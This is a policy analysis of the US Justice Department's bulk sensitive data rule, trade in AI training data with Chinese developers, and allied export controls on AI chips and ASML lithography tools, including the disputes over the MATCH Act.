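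CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a university guide for researchers, lists six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule also applies to "covered persons" linked to those countries, including companies based there, foreign companies at least half owned by such companies, the foreign employees and contractors of either, and foreigners who mainly live in one of the six countries. FTI Consulting's *The DOJ's Data Security Program* notes that the ownership test applies at each level of a chain of companies. The test resembles the BIS affiliates rule but, unlike that rule, has not been suspended.

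Citizenship matters less under this rule than under the deemed export rule. A Chinese engineer living in California is not a covered person unless the department names that engineer, but a Canadian who works for Tencent in Shenzhen is one.

The Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* sets these thresholds for "bulk" data.

| Data about Americans | Bulk if it covers more than |
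|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 meters | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as an email address with an advertising ID | 100,000 people |

The count covers twelve months of dealings between the same two parties. A company that sells a Chinese buyer 60 genomes in January and 50 different ones in June has passed the limit of 100. If a dataset mixes several categories, the lowest threshold applies. The rule applies even to anonymized or encrypted data (Proskauer, *DOJ Begins Enforcement of New Data Security Program*, 2025).

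The rule covers any amount of data that a seller markets as being about government or military personnel. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) reports that researchers at Duke University bought records on nearly 30,000 service members from American data brokers in 2023, for 12 to 32 cents each. At those prices, the whole set would have cost less than $10,000. The purchase was legal at the time, but selling the same records to a Chinese company now would violate the rule.

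The rule prohibits American companies from selling or licensing bulk data to a covered person, and prohibits nearly any deal that gives such a person access to bulk human genomic data. For other categories of data, an American company may hire a Chinese supplier, employ a covered person or accept a Chinese investor if it follows federal security requirements that keep them from using the data in readable form. Sales to other foreigners, such as a French company, must include a contract term that bars the buyer from passing the data on to a country of concern.

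The rule exempts ordinary financial services, telecommunications, routine administration within a corporate group, federally funded research, and much of the data that regulators need to approve drugs. The department can also license otherwise prohibited transactions.

### Three datasets

Suppose an American company has the genomes of 5,000 patients and a Shenzhen company wants to buy them to train a model that predicts disease. The rule prohibits the sale because the dataset is 50 times the threshold. It does not cover mouse genomes, or human genomes that anyone can already download from an open repository. It also exempts federally funded research, which allows some scientific sharing, but in April 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, separately closed its restricted databases to institutions in the six countries.

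**Chat logs.** If an American chatbot company wanted to sell a Chinese developer the conversations of two million American users, logs that included email and IP addresses would far exceed the threshold for linked identifiers. FTI Technology's *The DOJ's Data Security Program Rule and AdTech Risk* lists IP addresses and advertising IDs among the identifiers. The company could delete the identifiers, but conversations in which more than 10,000 people discuss their illnesses would still be bulk health data. It could probably sell the programming conversations on their own, which are among the most useful for training, once it had removed the identifiers and any other personal details.

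If those Americans use a Chinese company's chatbot instead, the company collects their conversations directly. No American company sells the data, so the ban on data sales does not apply.

**Public web pages.** Common Crawl, an American nonprofit, regularly copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download them for free. The pages contain many names, photographs and accounts of illness, but the rule excludes data that is lawfully and openly available to the public, and a free download involves no sale to prohibit. Chinese developers can therefore use the collection just as American developers do.

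The rule can also restrict selling access to a trained model in one unusual situation. In the Justice Department's example, a Chinese company's American subsidiary trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells access to its parent company. If the subsidiary knows that the chatbot can reproduce the patients' records, selling access counts as selling the records. Selling access to an ordinary model that has learned general medical knowledge from the same data does not.

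These results follow from the rule's main purpose, which is to stop foreign governments from using personal records for spying and blackmail. Location data can also be dangerous in war. In April 2026, US Central Command confirmed reports that adversaries had used commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf. Biden's order also mentioned that personal data could help build AI, but the rule expressly excludes data that does not relate to an individual. It therefore restricts a list of home addresses but not a collection of expert solutions to programming problems, which can be far more valuable to an AI developer.

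### The data broker law and enforcement

Congress passed a narrower law in April 2024, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act. It bars data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to entities they control, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The law has no volume threshold, so transferring a single record can violate it. But it applies only to brokers selling data they did not collect themselves. It would not stop the chatbot company in the example above from selling its logs, because the company collected them itself, but the Justice Department's rule would.

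The Justice Department began enforcing its rule in July 2025, and the whole rule was in effect by October 6, according to White & Case (2026). But Licata, a former Justice Department official who helped run the program, wrote in August 2026 that it had "largely remained inert" since the department published its guidance in April 2025. The department had not yet brought a civil case. The division that runs the program had lost many staff, and the administration's budget request for 2027 included no money for it, although the department had estimated that it needed about $15 million a year.

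Data brokers may still be selling to countries covered by the rule. In California state filings covering 2025, 33 brokers reported selling data to, or sharing it with, governments or companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The filings don't prove that any of them broke federal law, since some of the transfers may have been small, exempt or made before the rule took effect in April. But they give investigators an obvious list of companies to question.

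### What Europe counts as a transfer

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data, whatever the volume. A company may send data to a country that the EU has judged to protect it adequately. For other countries, including China, the company usually has to use approved contract terms and check that local law doesn't undermine them.

In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises TikTok for the EU, fined the company €530 million, mostly over access to European users' data from China. TikTok kept the data mainly on servers outside China, but staff in China could open it remotely. The regulator treated this remote access as a transfer and found that TikTok had not shown that the data was as well protected from the Chinese authorities as EU law requires. TikTok had also told the inquiry that it did not store European data in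 China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had found some there. The company appealed.

European data law therefore treats remote access in the opposite way from American chip law. If BIS had applied the European reasoning in 2009, it would have treated a customer in Shanghai who used a chip in Malaysia as receiving an export.

But the European rules protect privacy, and they restrict AI training no more than the American rule does. They don't apply to truly anonymous data, and they have no special category for material that improves a model.

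### American vendors and Chinese developers

The six largest Chinese AI developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to Forbes. Two entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure, which they said they had heard from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labeling in general and doesn't list practice environments separately. If it is right, the six developers spend an average of about $83 million each. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) puts spending on data companies at roughly $1 billion a year for each leading AI developer, about twelve times as much.

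ChinaTalk named nine vendors in November 2026 in connection with work for Chinese developers, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Invisible. The evidence varied, and being named did not mean a company had sold practice environments. Mercor's case is the best documented. ChinaTalk saw data indicating that it had sold Alibaba environments for software engineering, and Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that it has Chinese clients. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that he puts them at less than 1 percent of revenue and denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. His critics include the head of Micro1, a competitor with a commercial interest in the dispute. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor nevertheless plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese developers.

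There is clearly demand for training data. At a machine learning conference in Seoul in August, Tencent had a list of data it wanted to buy, including finance and cybersecurity data, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, which retells the Forbes report.

The benefit of the purchases is harder to judge. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these did much to improve Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Mercor trained an Alibaba model on 1,928 tasks written by specialists, and the model's success rate on 480 other tasks rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. That is a large gain from a small dataset, but Mercor was testing its own product, and the test does not show that Alibaba bought it.

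There is also evidence that Chinese developers make much of this material themselves. According to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026, in *Lambert*), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert visited several of them in spring 2026 and found that they preferred to build their own reinforcement learning data. Dagher quotes Lambert as finding "almost no data industry" in China on the same trip, and interprets this as a sign of dependence on American vendors. Chinese developers could be both building data and buying it from American vendors, since those without good local suppliers have to build it or import it.

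Chinese data suppliers are now growing quickly. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes UniPat, a start-up less than a year old that was reportedly raising about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation from investors including Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese developers pay up to 3,000 yuan (about $450) for one record of a user's actions in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of someone doing a work task.

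Dagher writes that virtually no laws govern American vendors' dealings with Chinese developers. The Entity List is a partial exception, because an unpublished practice environment is software that falls under the EAR. Surge would probably have needed a license to send environments to Z.ai after BIS listed the company in January 2025. BIS's usual reading of hosted software suggests that Surge would not have needed one if Z.ai's model used the environments remotely on Surge's servers. Neither Dagher nor EconoTimes reports how Surge would have delivered the environments.

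### Proposals to control training data

Dagher wants the president to extend the Justice Department's rule to custom training data. Vendors could not sell to listed Chinese developers, and would have to find out who owned any other customer and what it planned to train. Public datasets would stay unrestricted, partly because the emergency-powers law behind the rule does not let the president restrict "informational materials," such as publications. Dagher hopes to avoid that problem by regulating the service of producing data to a customer's order.

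Such a ban would be easier to enforce than one on distillation, because a data vendor has a handful of customers while a chatbot company has millions. A vendor also has thousands of contractors who might report a violation for a reward. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports that Republican congressman Michael McCaul has suggested a simpler penalty, denying government contracts to vendors that help companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military.

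The ban would do less about vendors in other countries. Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that Appen, an Australian company, already supplies Chinese developers. A ban would also give UniPat and its competitors more customers, much as chip controls do for Huawei. Unlike making chips, writing programming tasks doesn't require equipment that only a few foreign companies can make. A ban also wouldn't protect data from theft. Huxiu reports that Mercor lost 4 terabytes in a breach. But American vendors are better at managing experts and checking their work, so a ban would probably slow Chinese developers for a while, especially in specialized professional work.

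The case for controlling data that is already public is very weak. Copies of the main web collections are on computers all over the world, including in China, and no government can recall them. New restrictions would mostly affect universities and small companies, which depend on free data because they can't afford to make their own.

Biological data is the strongest candidate for a narrow control. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for the model, an American one trained on DNA, so it handled those viruses poorly. This suggests that withholding a small part of the data can remove a dangerous ability while leaving the rest of the model useful. But many viral genomes are public, and anyone with Evo 2's published weights can train it further on them.

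A control would therefore have to focus on measurements that laboratories have not published, such as which mutations help a virus spread or escape a vaccine. The Justice Department's rule doesn't cover these measurements because they describe viruses, not people. BIS already controls some unpublished technology for producing dangerous pathogens and could extend those controls to such measurements. But under section 734.7, the control would end as soon as a laboratory posted its results, unless BIS made an exception like the one for printable gun files.

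## What the allies control: the European Union, the Netherlands, Britain and Japan

European law is stricter than American law on transfers of personal data but less strict on exports of AI hardware. The rules on AI chips, rented computing and model weights are almost all American, though people often call the chip controls "Western." The EAR cover Nvidia's and AMD's advanced chips everywhere, so a dealer in Munich needs an American license to send an H100 to Shanghai, whatever German law requires. The allies' own controls matter most for chipmaking machines, because ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon in Japan are among the leading suppliers.

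### An arrangement that Russia can block

Most of the allies' lists are based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that has coordinated controls on weapons and dual-use goods since 1996. Members agree on a common list, but the arrangement is not a treaty, and each member writes the list into its own laws and decides for itself whom to license. One member cannot veto another's sale, as was possible for listed goods going to the Soviet bloc under CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor.

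Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can change its control list only by consensus, and Russia is a member. Since the invasion of Ukraine, a Russian veto has kept several items off the list, and a growing number of countries have adopted their own controls, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. Smaller updates still pass. According to WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls, the other members can't expel Russia because the arrangement has no procedure for it and Russia would not vote for its own removal. China is not a member but gets regular briefings. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) reports that an application from China would need the consent of all 42 members. If admitted, China could veto new entries, including any aimed at its own chip industry.

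The common list covers some AI hardware almost by accident. It has long included very fast computers, but it measures them in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations and AI developers rarely need. The limit is 70 trillion weighted operations per second. An H100 performs at least 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so even with the lower of the formula's two weights, a server with eight of them scores

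8 × 34 × 0.3 ≈ 82 trillion,

which is over the limit. Some newer AI chips do much less 64-bit arithmetic, so a server that is far better for AI can fall below it.

Countries that wanted to move faster began to coordinate without Russia. When BIS restricted gate-all-around technology and quantum computers in September 2024, it created a license exception for countries with equivalent controls. By then, nine European countries, Japan and Australia had adopted or announced such controls, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. The exception rewards countries for matching American rules, while later American proposals rely more on threats.

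### The European Union's list

The EU has one list of dual-use goods, but each member state issues its own licenses. The European Commission can update the list to reflect commitments that member states have made in groups such as Wassenaar, so Russia's veto there could keep items off the EU list too. Several countries, including France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, wrote national lists that differed in wording and coverage, so an exporter could need a license for a machine in one member state but not in another.

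To get around the veto, the member states told the Commission on May 23, 2025, that they had all accepted commitments beyond those agreed at Wassenaar (European Commission, 2025). The Commission then added the blocked items to the EU list in a new "500 series," which took effect on November 15, 2025. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes this as the first time the list has included emerging technologies that the international groups had not approved. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual use technologies* says that a government is less exposed to outside pressure when it acts with 26 others than when it acts alone.

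The new entries include lithography, etching and deposition equipment and some advanced computing chips. Entry 4A507 covers computers and components that contain chips described in 3A501, according to AFM, a Spanish association of machine-tool makers. The two entries mirror the American 4A090 and 3A090, but European exporters must check chips against the EU's own limits. A further update took effect on November 20, 2026, the day after the American rule on remote access. It extends the controls on chipmaking equipment, according to AEB's *Check your material master*.

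EU controls apply when goods leave the Union. Unlike the EAR, they generally don't apply when a chip is later re-exported, for example from Dubai to Shenzhen. Sending listed software or technology out of the EU electronically also counts as an export, but renting out access to a processor involves neither a shipment of goods nor such a transfer. Model weights are not on the EU control list.

### The Netherlands and ASML's machines

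The finest lines that one of ASML's lithography machines can print in one pass depend on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture, which describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather:

finest line ≈ 0.3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. The standard model has a numerical aperture of 0.33 and can print lines about 12 nanometers wide. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines because they have water under the lens, use 193-nanometer light with a numerical aperture of 1.35 and can print lines about 43 nanometers wide.

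A plant with only DUV machines can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multi-patterning. Each exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the previous one, so the rules classify immersion machines mainly by how accurately they align.

The Dutch government keeps EUV machines out of China and, since September 2023, has also required licenses for the most accurate immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. At the end of 2023, it withdrew part of a license for two of these models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

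Export control of two slightly older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, passed from the American government to the Dutch one in 2024. In October 2023 BIS had cut to zero the minimum share of American parts needed for its rules to apply to these machines when they were going to certain advanced Chinese plants, unless the exporting country had its own license requirement. The Netherlands introduced one in September 2024, and from then on ASML applied for licenses there instead of in the United States, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) reports that ASML expected no effect on its earnings.

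### Britain and Japan

Britain kept the EU's control list in its own law when it left the Union and has since updated it separately. The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) dates the most recent changes to December 16, 2025. In April 2024, Britain added national entries for emerging technologies, including quantum computers and gate-all-around transistors. It can also require a license for an unlisted item if officials tell the exporter that the item may be for military use in China. In principle, that power could cover AI chips or model weights, but only case by case.

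Japan has required export licenses for 23 categories of advanced chipmaking equipment since July 2023, including tools for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* notes that the rules formally apply to every destination, without singling out China. This lets Japan avoid naming China as a threat, while officials can still treat applications for exports there differently from those for exports to the United States.

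| | AI chips | Chipmaking tools | Remote access | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Partly: some advanced chips and computers that contain them, when they leave the EU | Yes: many advanced tools | No | No |
| Netherlands | As in the EU | Yes: no EUV machines for China, licenses for advanced immersion DUV | No | No |
| Britain | Partly: very fast computers, and military uses in China | Partly: common list and national entries | No | Only through controls on military and weapons uses |
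| Japan | Partly: very fast computers | Yes: 23 categories | No | No |

The remote access column matters most for cloud providers. Tencent's rental from a Japanese provider needed no Japanese license, and Nscale needed no British or Norwegian license to serve ByteDance. Those countries' laws still don't restrict such contracts.

### Servicing machines that are already in China

The foreign direct product rule fills most of the gaps in the allies' controls on AI chips, because it covers advanced chips made anywhere with American technology. BIS has the legal authority to apply the rule just as broadly to chipmaking machines, which contain American parts and depend on American software. In December 2024 it extended the rule to many foreign-made tools, but it exempted shipments from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries to protect the alliances.

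This restraint leaves a gap in the controls on servicing. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, replacement parts and software updates. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese plants. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so, even when their governments would no longer license the sale of the same machine.

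The Netherlands controls some servicing. Digital Watch's *Netherlands aligns with US on ASML export restrictions* reports that in 2024 the Dutch government began to require licenses for spare parts and software updates for restricted machines already in China. But the government can grant those licenses, and an engineer who adjusts a machine on site without bringing controlled parts or information isn't exporting anything on the control list.

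FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that ending this service could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. That is plausible for the most precise equipment, where a small misalignment ruins chips. But Chinese plants already use second-hand parts and outside engineers, so they could probably keep some machines running at lower output.

### Three disputes with Washington

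The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 put ten EU countries among its 18 favored partners and left out the other 17 EU members, including Poland, Austria and Portugal. Each of those 17 would have had a general quota of 790 million TPP of chips through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although approved data-center companies could have received more. The European Commission objected on the day Washington announced the rule, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

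The tiers also clashed with the EU's single market. Goods normally move freely between member states, but under the American rule a German company that sold controlled chips to a Polish one could have needed a license from Washington. The November 2026 rule removed the tiers and added a general license requirement for five countries, none of them in Europe.

In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would pressure allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking tools. As introduced, the bill gave US agencies 60 days to list the most important tools and the Chinese plants that use them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Allies had 150 days from enactment to show enough progress toward matching the American rules on sales and servicing.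 If they failed, the commerce secretary would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies, though CNAS (2026) notes that a national security waiver could extend the talks. The bill would take away much of the discretion BIS used when it exempted the Netherlands and Japan.

The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill for months. On November 26, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that it went "way too far" and that he would ask Washington not to enforce it if it passed (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was also working with the Commission, Germany and France, and had raised possible European countermeasures, according to a Reuters report cited by the state-run Global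 Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

His first aim was to keep the MATCH Act out of the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. That failed, at least at first, when a senior House Republican released a defense bill on December 8 that includes the act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, quote Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, as saying that this version is softer than the original. It would still stop allied companies from using American technology in several advanced tools that they are now allowed to sell to China. McGuire says the defense bill would also make Commerce require licenses for remote access to AI chips, which could directly affect cloud companies in allied countries.

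Neither chamber had voted on that text when it came out. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it could be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

**Penalties for tolerating evasion.** In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export system. It may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List. The rule's summary doesn't exempt allies or explain what counts as tolerating evasion. The term could cover a government that ignores smugglers, but also one that has no law against a rental that BIS prohibits.

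### Why the allies hold back

China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). IO+ gives a share of about a fifth but doesn't name a period. Its article *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. American toolmakers also lose sales to export controls, but their own government chose those controls.

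China can also retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers in Europe and elsewhere soon ran short of simple chips. The Dutch suspended their order within two months. Nexperia makes cheap parts, not AI chips, so the episode shows how easily China can put pressure on the allies through other industries.

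ASML also doubts that the policy will work. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales push Chinese competitors to build their own machines sooner. Nvidia argues similarly for keeping China dependent on its chips, and both companies have a commercial interest in the argument. It is weaker for lithography than for AI chips, because Huawei already sells AI chips in large numbers, while no Chinese company is known to sell a machine close to ASML's best. But each new restriction gives Chinese plants more reason to buy imperfect Chinese tools and help improve them.

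The Dutch government's main legal objection is that the bill applies outside the United States. A ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners," Stanciuc reports. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has insisted that allies should agree on restrictions through consultation. The allies also have less legal power to act alone. The Commission cannot add items to the EU list at will, and neither the EU nor Japan has a counterpart to the foreign direct product rule.

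The bill's supporters answer that consultation has been too slow. FDD Action argues that Chinese plants have imported hundreds of older DUV machines and used multi-patterning to make advanced chips with them. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) describes the targets as tools that adversaries can't build themselves, a criterion meant to limit the bill to cases where a ban would hurt them. The sponsors also want equal treatment for American companies, because national security gains little when an American company gives up a sale and a Japanese competitor makes it instead.

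According to CNAS, the underlying difficulty is coordination, because restrictions work only if all the main suppliers join and no country wants to give up the Chinese market first. A common deadline could help, but CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that the bill's breadth raises serious questions for relations with Europe. If the Dutch government treats the deadline as coercion, it may do only what American law forces it to, and Washington would lose the willing cooperation that produced the 2023 and 2024 controls.

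### Could smuggling move to allied countries?

Konstantin Pilz of the Center for Technology and Statecraft expects the new license requirements in Southeast Asia to push smugglers toward Japan, Taiwan and Europe. A Japanese or German buyer without a Chinese parent company still needs no license, and large orders are easier to explain in countries that already have many data centers.

So far this is a forecast, since the shipments that Kondi traced went through other Asian countries. Smugglers may also find allied countries riskier, because company records are generally better there and customs officers have more resources. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, though that does little to stop front companies that officials haven't identified.

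Local law affects which charges prosecutors can bring once the police find a shipment. Singapore's prosecutors had to rely on fraud charges. Sending a computer covered by 4A507 from the EU to China without a license is an offense under European law, so a German prosecutor would not have to prove that the smugglers deceived a seller. For chips below the EU's limits, the prosecutor would need another charge.

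Kondi recommends sustained coordination between BIS and its regional partners, and checks on users after the sale. BIS would need the same help in Tokyo, Taipei and Berlin, since its officers can't search a warehouse there without local consent. Threatening penalties may persuade a government that has ignored the problem, but BIS would find it hard to carry out that threat against Japan or the Netherlands while Washington is also asking them to give up sales of chipmaking tools.
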